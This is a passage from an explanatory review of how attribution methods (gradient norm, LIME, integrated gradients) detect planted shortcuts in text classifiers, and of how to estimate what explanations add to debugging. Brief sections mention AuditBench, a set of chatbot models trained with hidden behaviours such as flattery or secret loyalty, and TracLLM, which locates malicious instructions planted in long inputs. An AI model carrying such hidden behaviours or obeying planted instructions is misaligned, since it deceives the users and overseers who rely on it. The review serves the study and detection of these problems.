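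Idahl and colleagues adapted these measures from Niven and Kao (2019). *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* applied them to a shortcut that nobody had planted. The task was to choose which of two statements connects a reason to a claim. When only one statement contained "not", that statement was correct 61% of the time, and such cases made up 64% of the dataset. BERT's best run scored 77%, and BERT still reached 71% when it saw only the two statements, without the reason or the claim.

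### Adoptable and natural

A good decoy has to be one that a classifier will actually learn. Training favours whichever rule reduces errors most, and words of praise and criticism already predict most labels in film reviews. The decoy therefore has to be simpler than those rules or much more useful for predicting labels, and common enough to matter. It also has to suit the model, since a classifier that ignores word order can't learn a decoy based on a word's position.

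The decoy should also be natural, meaning that it could plausibly occur in real data and that each text still reads normally. Otherwise people may spot it in the raw texts. A control group without explanations would then find the bug as easily as everyone else, and explanations would appear to add nothing.

These requirements conflict because the changes that make a decoy easy to learn also make it easy to see. *Interpretations are useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes inserting "text" at a random place in every positive sentence of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and "video" in every negative one. This decoy is very easy to learn, but it produces ungrammatical sentences like "the performances take text the movie to a higher level", which are unlikely to occur in real reviews. Anyone who reads a few will probably notice the decoy.

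The "movie" decoy is much harder to see. Idahl and colleagues created it only by deleting reviews, so reviewers wrote every remaining sentence. The only trace is the absence of certain texts, which nobody can notice by reading the others. However, with this method the researcher can't control how common the decoy is. "Movie" occurs in less than 3.3% of the texts. Idahl and colleagues call this figure applicability, although by their own definition it is decoy coverage.

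Rieger and colleagues also tried two decoys between these extremes. In the first, "the" appeared only with one label and "a" only with the other. In the second, "he" and "she" indicated the label, which produced grammatical but odd sentences such as "pacino is the best she's been in years".

Models can learn a rare decoy more easily than Idahl and colleagues expected. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) replaced actors' names in IMDB reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They matched the actors' gender to keep the sentences coherent. GPT-2 was noticeably affected even when only 0.1% of the training reviews contained a shortcut. At 1%, it misclassified every test review that named the wrong actor for its sentiment. Even an imperfect shortcut had an effect. With the names at 0.1% and a productivity of 0.8,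 accuracy on such reviews still fell by 4%. But the reviews were cut to two sentences, which probably gave a name more influence than it would have in a full review.

### Checking that the classifier learned it

To check that a model has adopted the decoy, Idahl and colleagues propose training one model on the decoy dataset and another on the original, then comparing them on the original data. If the first model relies on the decoy, it should do substantially worse. If the decoy is rare, the comparison has to use only the affected texts, because overall accuracy would hardly change.

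The model with the "movie" bug scored 47.5% on test reviews containing the word, but Idahl and colleagues don't report an ordinary model's score on the same reviews, although their check requires both. The gap is probably large, since BERT normally gets well over 90% of SST-2 sentences right. But a low score doesn't show which mistakes the model makes. A classifier that labels every "movie" review positive would score the share of those reviews that are positive, which could easily be 47.5%. To check whether the model does this, a researcher could count how many negative "movie" reviews it labels positive, then replace "movie" with "film" and count again.

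The comparison also needs changing for inserted words. It works for "movie" because the original test set contains negative reviews with that word. That set has no sentences with a misplaced "text", so it can't show how the classifier handles them. After training with "text" and "video", Rieger and colleagues' LSTM did poorly on unaltered sentences (56.6%) only because the two words had been in every training sentence, so the model could classify those sentences while learning almost nothing else. If the inserted words had been in 3% of the sentences, the model could have relied on them completely wherever they appeared and still have done well on the original test set.

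Eshuijs and colleagues solve this by testing three versions of each review: one with its original actor, one with the "good" actor, whose name went with positive reviews in training, and one with the "bad" actor. With shortcuts in 0.3% of the training reviews, the results were:

| Review's true label | Original actor | "Good" actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.09% | 96.78% | 54.30% |
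| Negative | 69.91% | 33.43% | 87.41% |

They summarise adoption as the average loss of accuracy when the name contradicts the review:

½ [(84.09 − 54.30) + (69.91 − 33.43)] = 33.1 points

This is much stronger evidence than a single low score, because only the name changes and the errors go in the direction expected from the planted rule. Accuracy also rises when the name agrees with the label, which would not happen if unfamiliar names merely confused the classifier.

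### How long the search takes

With a verified bug, researchers can ask how many explanations a person has to read before finding it. That depends on how often the decoy turns up, since explanations of other texts can't reveal it. If a share c of the texts contains the decoy, the chance that a random sample of n texts includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

For c = 0.033 and n = 20, this is 1 − 0.967²⁰, or about 49%. A developer needs about 90 texts to be 95% certain of seeing an affected one.

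| Shortcut | Share of texts | Chance of seeing it in 20 texts | Texts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Posting" in newsgroup posts | 22% | 99% | 13 |
| "movie" | 3.3% | 49% | 90 |
| "he" or "she" | 2% | 33% | 149 |
| Planted actor names | 0.3% | 6% | 998 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because one odd highlight rarely convinces anyone. A developer who needs to see "movie" highlighted in three reviews before suspecting a pattern would have to read about 190 texts to have a 95% chance of seeing all three.

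Many studies avoid this problem by showing people only texts affected by the bug. Idahl and colleagues point out that choosing those texts takes knowledge that a real developer doesn't have. The choice can greatly increase how many people find the bug. Suppose a person who sees an explanation of an affected text has a 30% chance of recognising the bug, independently each time. After 20 affected texts, 99.9% of people will have found it, but only 18% will have if the 20 texts are drawn at random from a set in which 3.3% are affected.

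Showing only affected texts can also hide differences between explanation methods. If a better method raises the chance of recognizing the bug in an affected text from 30% to 60%, the success rate with 20 affected texts stays at practically 100%, and the study finds no difference. With random texts, the success rate rises from 18% to 33%.

### Choosing which texts to read

A developer can do better than random sampling by letting software choose the texts. Ribeiro and colleagues' method, submodular pick, starts with a budget B, the number of explanations that a person is willing to read. It then works as follows:

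1. Explain every text, and let W_ij be the size of word j's score in text i.
2. Give each word an overall importance, I_j = √(Σ W_ij), summed over all texts i.
3. Pick the text whose highlighted words have the greatest total importance.
4. Pick the next text in the same way, but ignore words that an earlier pick has already shown. Stop after B texts.

This step-by-step selection always captures at least 63% of the importance that the best possible set of B texts would.

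In the invented collection, suppose "movie" has a score of 0.5 in each of its 22 reviews. Its importance is √11, or 3.3, while a word with the same score in a single review has an importance of only 0.7. The method therefore strongly favours showing a "movie" review early. But it gains nothing from showing a second one, so the developer may see the word highlighted only once, perhaps beside "gorgeous" and "witty", and not recognise a pattern. The method also depends on explanations that highlight only a few words, because if "the" had a score of 0.02 in 550 reviews, it would have the same importance as "movie".

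Submodular pick considerably helped crowd workers who chose between the two newsgroup classifiers after reading six explanations. With randomly chosen texts, 75% picked the better classifier, according to Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*. Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated users choosing between two classifiers of book or DVD reviews. Submodular pick again worked better than choosing texts at random, especially when the user saw few texts.

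Neither experiment gives much evidence about rare bugs. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the newsgroup posts, so even a random sample of six has a 77% chance of including it. In the simulation, each of the ten artificial features occurred in 10% of the texts with one label and 20% of those with the other. Submodular pick also shifts some of the work from people to computers, since it has to explain every text before it selects any. Ribeiro and colleagues needed up to three seconds per text to explain a random forest with LIME on a laptop. At three seconds each, 10,000 texts take about eight hours.

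Idahl and colleagues consider clustering the explanations more promising, though they didn't try it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for images. Software computes an explanation for every input, compares every pair of explanations, and groups the similar ones. If the "movie" reviews formed one of ten groups, a developer could look at a few explanations from each group and see "movie" repeatedly in that one.

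The groups are clearest when the shortcut is common. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) shows two well-separated groups for a digit classifier, in a dataset where half of the zeros were red. It also reports that the method works poorly when the groups differ greatly in size, which would probably be a problem for a word that appears in 3% of reviews. Reviews are also harder to compare than images. Software can compare two images pixel by pixel, but "movie" appears at a different position in each review, so the software would have to match scores by word, and most short reviews have few words in common.

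A third option is to list suspicious phrases for the whole dataset instead of choosing texts. *DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) collects phrases that occur often and tend to accompany one prediction. It puts each phrase into contexts that are neutral to the classifier, and keeps the phrase if the classifier still predicts the same label with an average probability above 0.7. On SST-2 this left 17 rules, which a developer can read in a few minutes. However, the search covered only sequences of two or more tokens, so it could reveal the "movie" bug only through a phrase such as "this movie".

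Zhang and colleagues, who include Anand from the 2021 proposal, tested their method on decoys in four datasets. They planted phrases such as "ike hurricane october precipitation" in 20% or 80% of the texts, with 60% or 90% of the affected texts sharing a label. At 80% and 90%, the method recovered the decoys on every dataset except SST-2. There, the method may have missed a real bug, or the classifier may not have learned the phrases. Test accuracy can't show which happened, because the test texts contained no decoys.

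### What exists in place of the benchmark

Idahl and colleagues wanted a shared collection of decoy datasets and models with verified bugs, so that researchers could compare explanation methods on the same bugs. They don't appear to have released one, and nobody else seems to have built one for text classifiers. The closest alternative is probably Eshuijs and colleagues' dataset, which comes with code and lets researchers vary how common the shortcut is and how reliably it predicts the label, but it covers only one kind of shortcut. Bastings and colleagues' protocol for planting shortcuts doesn't include a set of finished models.

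Ravuru and Srivastava avoid planting bugs by confirming shortcuts that a classifier learned from ordinary data. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled by toxicity, they found ten patterns, six of which include words for demographic groups. Editing the patterns out with a language model showed that BERT and RoBERTa relied on all ten, although one fell short on BERT under a stricter test that removed each pattern separately. But their method finds only patterns that a line of code can express, and nobody knows how many others the classifier has learned, so a researcher can't calculate what share of its bugs an explanation method reveals.

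The nearest thing to the proposed collection is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 chatbot language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigates each model within a fixed limit of 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the behaviour. This design meets both of Idahl and colleagues' demands, since the researchers check that the behaviour is present and limit the search. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second model generate varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Some tools produced relevant evidence when tested alone but didn't help the agent, which supports measuring debugging utility directly. None of the tools was a word-scoring method.

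Even here, it has remained difficult to verify that a planted behaviour is present. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that each of their Llama models shows its planted behaviour more often than the original Llama does. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter standard to 13 AuditBench models, with Qwen3-14B as the ordinary model for comparison. Each model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between its rate and the ordinary model's had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed, so an investigator who finds nothing in one of the other six may not have missed anything.

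It is also unclear how far results on planted bugs apply to natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that planted behaviours come from narrow training, that results can vary considerably with the training method, and that a tool's advantage may not carry over to behaviours that arise on their own. The "movie" decoy uses real texts, but the same doubt applies because a researcher chose the word and removed every counterexample.

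## Measuring which methods point at the planted words

Bastings and colleagues (2021, revised 2022) compared the most common scoring methods on BERT and on an LSTM by planting words that no reviewer would write. These words are less natural than "movie", but there is no doubt that a correct ranking puts them at the top.

### From a shortcut to a known answer

The protocol of Bastings and colleagues has six steps:

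1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single word that determines the label.
2. Draw texts at random from a real dataset, insert the planted words at random positions, and set each label by the shortcut, whatever the text says. Add these texts to the original training data, and build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one classifier on the original data and another of the same design on the mixed data. Both should do about equally well on the original test set.
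4. Run both on the synthetic test set to verify that the second classifier uses the shortcut.
5. Score the words of each synthetic test text with every method.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted words.

The synthetic texts made the training data 20% larger, so about one text in six contained a working shortcut. That is five times the share of texts that contain "movie" in Idahl and colleagues' dataset.

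Bastings and colleagues tried three shortcuts. With a single token, one planted word means a negative label and another means a positive one. With a token in context, those two words determine the label only if a third planted word also occurs in the text. With an ordered pair, both words occur and the label depends on which comes first. In their example, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes before "onea".

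For the last two shortcuts, they also put single planted words into some of the original texts without changing the labels. "A charming and zeroa fun movie" stays positive, so a classifier that reacts to "zeroa" alone will make mistakes in training. These shortcuts test whether a method gives high scores to words whose influence depends on other words, as with "not" and "good", but not whether the explanation shows how the words work together. A method that highlights both "zeroa" and "onea" gets a perfect score, but the highlights would look the same in either order, so a developer couldn't tell from one text that order matters.

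### Verifying the shortcut

The classifiers trained on mixed data correctly classified at least 99.7% of the synthetic test texts on every dataset, while those trained on the original data got 50% right. Step 2 sets the labels regardless of what the text says, so a classifier that judges only sentiment can do no better than chance. If a classifier is nearly always right, the planted words must override everything else in the text. On the original test sets, the planted shortcuts lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average, so a developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would not have noticed them.

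This is convincing for the single token but not fully for the other two shortcuts, because every text in the synthetic test set contains the complete shortcut. A classifier that ignored the third word in the token-in-context shortcut would still score 100%, and ranking that word low would then be correct. Training discourages the classifier from ignoring the word, because it also includes texts in which one of the words has no effect. But anyone who repeats the protocol should also measure accuracy on texts with only part of the shortcut.

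### Two measures

Precision at k is the share of the k planted words that appear in the top k places, averaged over all texts. Here k is 1 for the single token and 2 for the other shortcuts. Mean rank is how far down the ranking a reader has to go to find all the planted words, again averaged over all texts:

p@k = average of (planted words in the top k) / k

mean rank = average position of the lowest-ranked planted word

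(The printed formula for mean rank has two sets the wrong way round, but the description in words is clear.)

Suppose two methods rank the seven words of "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" as follows:

| Method | Ranking, highest score first | p@2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | zeroa, charming, onea, fun, movie, and, a | 1/2 | 3 |
| B | zeroa, charming, movie, fun, and, a, onea | 1/2 | 7 |

Suppose also that both methods put the two planted words first in a second text, so each gets a precision of 1 and a rank of 2. Averaged over the two texts, both methods have a precision of 0.75, but the mean rank is 2.5 for A and 4.5 for B. A developer who reads a few words past the top would find the whole shortcut with A but not with B.

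### The best method depends on the classifier

Bastings and colleagues used SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. The table shows precision on the three datasets, in that order. Integrated gradients starts from the mask token for BERT and from the unknown-word token for the LSTM. LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text, with the unknown-word token replacing removed words.

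| Classifier and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm (L2) | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.96, 1.00 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.77, 0.59 | 0.77, 0.71, 0.78 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71, 0.99, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.62, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.61, 0.47 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29, 0.59, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 |
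| LSTM, gradient norm (L2) | 0.95, 1.00, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.56 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.84, 0.66, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.80, 0.66 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.87, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.76, 0.35, 0.68 | 0.92, 0.81, 0.88 |

Random rankings had a precision between 0 and 0.10, so every method in the table found the planted words far more often than chance.

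For BERT, the gradient norm had a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Its lowest precision was 0.87, for the token in context on IMDB's long reviews. Its mean rank there was still 2, the best possible value after rounding, so a planted word that missed the top two places was usually only slightly lower. LIME was about as good as the gradient norm on single tokens but clearly worse on the other shortcuts. For the token in context on IMDB, its precision was 0.77 and its mean rank was 97, so some planted words ranked very low.

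On the LSTM, the gradient norm's precision was close to 0.5 for every two-word shortcut, as it would be if the method found one planted word and missed the other. Gradient times input, the worst of the four methods on BERT, had perfect precision on single tokens, so a developer who tested it only on those would have trusted it too much. For the token in context on IMDB, its precision fell to 0.35 and its mean rank was 212, worse than the 161 for random rankings.

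Bastings and colleagues suggest that the gradient norm works better on BERT because of BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past that layer unchanged and may make the gradients less noisy. They did not test this explanation.

### A large score with the wrong sign

Gradient times input may have come closer to finding the shortcut in BERT than its precision suggests. With the single token on SST-2, it put the planted word first in 29% of sentences, but its mean rank was 17. For the average to be that high, the word's average position in the other 71% must have been about 24th:

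0.29 × 1 + 0.71 × 23.5 ≈ 17

SST-2 sentences average 20 tokens, and somewhat more after the insertion, so the planted word was usually at or near the bottom. The same calculation gives the same result for the other two datasets.

Bastings and colleagues ranked words from the most positive score to the most negative, so the word at the bottom has the most negative score, not the one closest to zero. Gradient times input therefore seems to have given the planted word a large score nearly every time, but often with the wrong sign. The tables don't include a ranking by absolute size. A developer looking at coloured highlights would probably still have noticed the planted word, though it would have been in the colour for evidence against the label.

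The gradient norm may therefore do better partly because it has no sign to get wrong. But a developer who sees "movie" at the top of a gradient-norm ranking still has to replace the word and rerun the classifier to find out whether the classifier treats it as praise.

### How settings change the verdict

Averaging a token's gradient values instead of taking their norm can reverse a ranking. Suppose the values are (0.6, −0.5, −0.1) for a planted word and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) for an ordinary one. The L2 norms are 0.79 and 0.17, so the planted word ranks first. The means are 0 and 0.1, which puts the ordinary word first. On BERT, replacing the norm with the mean reduced precision from 0.87–1.00 to 0.34–0.46. The choice between the L1 and L2 norms made almost no difference.

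For integrated gradients, the choice of baseline mattered most. With the single token on SST-2, the method's precision on BERT was 0.29 with a baseline of zeros, 0.71 with the mask token and 0.79 with the padding token, which normally fills up short texts. For the ordered pair on the same dataset, however, the padding token gave a precision of only 0.14, against 0.71 for the mask token. Using the classifier's probability instead of the raw score behind it lowered the mask baseline's precision on the single token from 0.71 to 0.48.

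LIME found the single token in BERT's toxicity classifier 67% of the time with 100 altered copies of the input, 98% with 1,000 and 100% with 3,000. For the token in context on SST-2, LIME's precision was 0.88 when it replaced removed words with the unknown-word token and 0.62 when it used the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT sees the unknown-word token during fine-tuning but not the mask token. Deleting the words was worse on average, though slightly better than either token for the ordered pair on IMDB.

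A developer can choose among these settings by planting a shortcut of the suspected type in a copy of the training data.

### Why another study found only 12% to 13%

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, got much worse results for gradient methods on a BERT classifier. They added "dragon" to positive reviews and "lizard" to negative ones in 30% of the SST-2 training texts. The planted word had the highest score 12.1% of the time for gradients and 13.5% for integrated gradients, about twice as often as in a random ranking.

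Bastings and colleagues attribute these rates to the settings used by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who averaged each token's gradient instead of taking its norm. This is probably only part of the reason, because when Bastings and colleagues averaged the gradient themselves, they still found the single token in SST-2 41% to 43% of the time.

In Pezeshkpour and colleagues' data, "dragon" always agreed with the sentiment of the review. The words of praise were enough to classify the text, so the classifier had less need to learn the planted word. In Bastings and colleagues' data, the planted word contradicts the text about half the time, so the classifier has to rely on it to classify correctly. Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not report testing whether their classifier relied on "dragon" and "lizard", so some of the explanations that seem to fail may correctly describe a classifier that mostly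 used other words.

They did run such a test on the numerical ratings in IMDB reviews. Inverting the rating flipped the predicted label in 34% of test reviews, so the classifier used ratings. Averaged gradients ranked a number from 1 to 10 among the top five words in 64% of reviews, and integrated gradients did so in 78%.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues' best method found "dragon" or "lizard" 99% of the time. For each test text, the method takes the 10% of training texts with the most similar BERT representations and the 10% with the least similar, then fits a simple model that tells the two groups apart by their words. It flags the word with the largest weight. But for a positive review, the similar texts will be mostly positive and the dissimilar ones mostly negative. "Dragon" occurs in many of the first group and none of the second, so it would stand out even if BERT ignored it. The method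 is good at finding suspicious words in training data, but the 99% is weak evidence about what the classifier uses.

### How far the results reach

Every text in the synthetic test set contained the shortcut, so precision doesn't measure how hard it is to find an affected text. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2022) therefore proposes combining scores over a whole dataset, since single texts don't reveal general patterns. Two of its authors also worked on the protocol.

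The test also doesn't measure false alarms. Words like "zeroa" have no meaning from BERT's pre-training, unlike "movie" or an actor's name, so a method that simply ranked unfamiliar words first would get a perfect score. The gradient norm doesn't do this on the LSTM, where it misses many of the planted words, but the published results can't rule out that it does so on BERT. The training data already contain texts that could be used to check this, where "zeroa" appears without "onea" and has no effect on the label. A method that responds to context should rank "zeroa" high when "onea" is also present and lower when it isn't.

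Unlike most natural shortcuts, the planted rules have no exceptions. A rating of 7/10 sometimes accompanies a negative review, so a classifier may treat the rating as one piece of evidence among many, which makes it less clear which word should rank first. The experiments covered only English texts with two possible labels. Each result comes from a single trained classifier, so small differences between methods may not hold for another training run. The large gap between the gradient norm and gradient times input on BERT is more trustworthy because it appears on all three datasets.

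Bastings and colleagues also left out methods that score combinations of words, though such methods would suit the two-word shortcuts well. They did not ask people to find the shortcuts either. The evidence supports their narrow recommendation that a developer who wants to know whether a simple combination of words determines a BERT classifier's label should use the gradient norm.

### Has the ranking held for language models?

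No published study appears to have repeated the full comparison on large language models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of scoring methods, still calls the protocol important because it provides a known answer, which human annotations can't provide.

The closest later test used GPT-2, a small, old language model. Eshuijs and colleagues took 1,000 positive reviews and made two versions of each, one with the planted "bad" actor and one with a random name. They measured how well the absolute scores separated planted names from random ones. LIME did better than integrated gradients, as it mostly had on BERT with the two-word shortcuts. They did not test the gradient norm, so the main BERT result remains unchecked. Their measure is also more lenient than precision, since a planted name only has to score higher than other names, not every other word in the review.

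Their own method, Head-based Token Attribution, separated the names about as well as LIME and left a wider gap between the two groups, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. It works in three steps:

1. Find the attention heads whose output clearly favours one label.
2. For each token, multiply the attention that a head gives it by the evidence for the label that the head would take from it.
3. Add up the results over the chosen heads.

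This takes one run of the model, while LIME takes at least 1,000. But Eshuijs and colleagues designed the method after studying how these same GPT-2 classifiers process actors' names, so it had an advantage in this test. They warn that if a model gathers its evidence at the final full stop, the method could wrongly rank it as the most important token.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, planted label tokens in 80% of the training texts for two small relatives of BERT and tracked the scores during training. The planted token's share of the total score peaked around the third of five passes through the data, while accuracy on clean texts stayed high. The paper used absolute values of gradient times input, which avoids wrong signs, but tested no other method.

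Larger models have been tested in other ways. *Learning to Explain: Prototype-Based Surrogate Models for LLM Classification* (2025) ranked methods on Llama, Qwen and Mistral classifiers by six faithfulness measures. Integrated gradients had an average rank of 2.46, ahead of occlusion at 3.01 and SHAP at 3.60. Integrated gradients had done worse than LIME on BERT, so this result gives some reason to doubt that the BERT ranking carries over to larger models, although the two comparisons used different sets of methods and different measures. Basu and Chakraborty's finding that gradient rankings sometimes do worse than random words on language models adds to the doubt.

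*TracLLM* (2025) looks for malicious instructions planted in long inputs, so the correct answer is known, but only for whole passages. With five planted documents, changing how the software combined Shapley scores raised precision and recall from 0.78 to as much as 0.90. Settings therefore still matter on newer models, but this result doesn't help a developer choose a method for single words.

Some choices that worked for BERT also have no direct equivalent in a typical language model. Integrated gradients did best overall with the mask token as its baseline, but most language models predict the next word and are trained without a mask token. Madsen and colleagues point out that these models have no trained baseline, because they have not been trained to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The gradient norm needs no baseline, and developers can already compute it for Gemma, Llama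 2 and Mistral with the tool in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024). Nobody has shown that it finds planted words in those models as reliably as it did in BERT.

A repeat would also have to specify which output the attribution scores explain. A BERT classifier outputs one number per label, but a language model may write several sentences of reasoning before it names a label. If the scores fall mostly on that reasoning, they reveal little about which words in the review mattered. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading such scores as if they explained the effect of the prompt. An experimenter could avoid this by having the model answer with only the label, but that would no longer test the model as people use it.

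A developer using an encoder like BERT can repeat the test on their own classifier instead of relying on rankings from 2021. All of Bastings and colleagues' experiments, which covered two kinds of classifier, three datasets and three shortcuts, took 35 hours on specialised hardware that is now several generations old. Repeating the protocol for one classifier and one suspected type of shortcut would take a small fraction of that time.

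## Estimating what an explanation could add before running a study

A method can rank the planted word first and still not help anyone find the bug. Testing whether it helps requires a study with people, which is slow and expensive, so most studies compare only a few methods. When explanations make no difference in such a study, they may have been bad, or the task may have left little room for improvement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose calculating how much improvement is possible before running the study.

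### Debugging as a decision

Their framework describes a task as a decision under uncertainty. For a developer who is checking a classifier for the "movie" bug, it has five parts:

- State s: the fact the developer doesn't know, here whether the classifier has the bug.
- Action a: report a bug or approve the classifier.
- Payoff u(a, s): for example, 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one.
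- Signal v: what the developer sees, such as a text, its predicted label and some highlighted words.
- Probabilities: how common each state is, and how often each signal occurs in each state.

An ideal reasoner knows these probabilities and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Given a type of signal V, this reasoner's average payoff is

R(V) = Σ p(v) × max over a of [ Σ p(s | v) u(a, s) ]

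where the outer sum covers all signals v and the inner sum all states s. The value of information is R(V) − R(nothing), the improvement over acting on the prior probabilities alone. If half of all classifiers have the bug, R(nothing) is 0.5, so no signal can be worth more than 0.5.

Participants in a study need to know most of this too. Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that researchers often give participants one payoff, or none, and then score them by another. A participant who thinks missing a bug is far worse than raising a false alarm will report bugs freely, and researchers who count only correct answers will mistake this for poor judgement.

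Guo and colleagues define three quantities. X is the input, and H is the decision that a person makes without the explanation:

theoretic value = R(X) − R(nothing)

human-complementary value = R(H and X) − R(H)

behavioural value = people's average payoff with the explanation − their average payoff without it

In one example, an estate agent estimates the sale price of a house from its age, building material and number of bedrooms. For an ideal reasoner, these facts reduce the average error by 24.2 percentage points. But if the reasoner already knows the agent's estimate, the facts reduce it by only 9 points, because the estimate reflects much of the same information. An explanation that helps agents use these facts better can therefore reduce their error by far less than 24.2 points.

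A researcher can calculate the first two quantities before showing anyone an explanation, and drop the task if either is small. Measuring the behavioural value requires an experiment with people. This value can be negative, since an explanation may mislead them.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

The definition of theoretic value doesn't mention the explanation at all. The reason is the paper's Proposition 1, which concerns explanations calculated from the input X and the prediction Ŷ. If Z is such an explanation, then

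R(X, Ŷ and Z) = R(X and Ŷ)

Suppose a classifier flags fake hotel reviews, and software highlights the ten words with the largest weights in each review. The classifier is fixed, so the review determines the highlights. Someone who has the review and knows how the software works could produce the highlights without being shown them. Seeing them therefore doesn't change the probability that the review is fake, p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ), or which action is best. This is a case of a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell that a processed copy of information is never worth more than the original, whatever the payoff.

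If this is right, such explanations help only because people process information imperfectly. Guo and colleagues describe one reader who takes in only a degraded version of the input and another who has the right beliefs but doesn't always choose the best action. Highlighted words could help both readers. They may be easier to interpret than the full text, and a reader can compare them with their own idea of which words should matter, then trust the prediction less if the two conflict. A reader who knows nothing about hotel reviews can't make this comparison and doesn't benefit.

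The upper bound is therefore the same for every explanation method. Hullman calls it a property of the task rather than of the method.

### When the unknown is the classifier itself

The proposition seems to fail for debugging, at least in this form. It assumes that the text and the prediction determine the explanation, which is true only if the classifier is fixed. A developer who is looking for a bug doesn't know which rules the classifier has learned, and the explanation depends on those rules:

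z = E(x, ŷ, f)

A sound classifier and one with the "movie" bug may both label "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive, but the highlights can differ. LIME's scores summarise the classifier's outputs for altered copies of the sentence that the developer has never seen, and gradients depend on the network's internal weights. Because these explanations measure the classifier, they can contain information that the text and its label lack.

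The paper's debugging example avoids this problem by treating the correct labels for new texts as the unknown state. The action is to produce an improved classifier, and the payoff is that classifier's accuracy. The proposition holds here because the correct label of a new review doesn't depend on which classifier the developer has. But an ideal reasoner who knows how labels relate to texts would write the best possible classifier and discard the old one without finding out what was wrong with it. Real developers trained a classifier because they lack that knowledge.

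The auditing example is closer to a search for bugs. Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. An auditor sees a prompt, a model's continuation, and descriptions of the internal patterns that were active, and has to decide which model wrote the continuation. Two models could write the same continuation with different internal activity, so the descriptions can contain information that the visible text doesn't.

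The definition of theoretic value has a problem here too. The experiment assigns a model to each prompt at random, so the prompt alone contains no information about the model. Taken literally, R(X) − R(nothing) is zero, however informative the continuation and the internal patterns are. The paper's estimation method avoids this by grouping the prompts within groups of similar continuations and explanations, so the resulting "input" signal already contains information from the explanations. It may still give a usable ceiling, but it can't show whether the explanations add anything to the text.

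The proposition still holds if the classifier itself counts as part of what the developer has. The explanation is then derived entirely from what the developer already has, so it helps only by saving work. This describes most debugging fairly well, since developers usually have the classifier and can run it as often as they like. But an ideal reasoner with the weights could work out how the classifier treats every possible text and would find almost any bug. The best achievable performance is therefore close to perfect for every task, which doesn't help in choosing a method. A more useful way to compare methods is to calculate how much a reader could gain from adding one particular explanation to the text and label, R(X, Ŷ and Z) − R(X and Ŷ), because for debugging this difference depends on the method.

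### A worked diagnosis

Suppose half of all classifiers have the "movie" bug, and a scoring method flags "movie" in 90% of affected texts when the classifier has the bug and in 20% when it doesn't. Suppose also that both kinds of classifier give the text the same label, so a developer who sees only the text and label can identify whether the classifier has the bug with just 50% accuracy. The developer knows which word to look for and reports a bug whenever the method flags it.

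With one text that contains "movie", the chance of a correct diagnosis is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85

The explanation adds 35 points, where Proposition 1 would allow none. But only about 3.3% of the texts in Idahl and colleagues' dataset contain the word, and the explanation of any other text leaves the developer guessing. With one randomly chosen text, the chance is

0.033 × 0.85 + 0.967 × 0.5 ≈ 0.512

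So the same method adds either 35 points or 1.2 points, depending on how the developer picks the text. Even a perfect method, which always flagged the word in buggy classifiers and never in sound ones, would reach only 51.7% on a random text. With 20 random texts, the original method would reach about 68% if its errors on different texts were independent, but they probably aren't, because a method that wrongly flags a word in one sentence is likely to do so in similar ones.

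The human-complementary value depends on what the developer has already worked out. Suppose a developer who has studied the training data guesses correctly 70% of the time, and these guesses are unrelated to the method's errors. For one affected text, the best policy is still to follow the flag whenever it contradicts the guess, so accuracy stays at 85% and the explanation adds 15 points instead of 35. If participants in a study improved from 70% to 76%, the behavioural value would be 6 points, or 40% of the 15 available.

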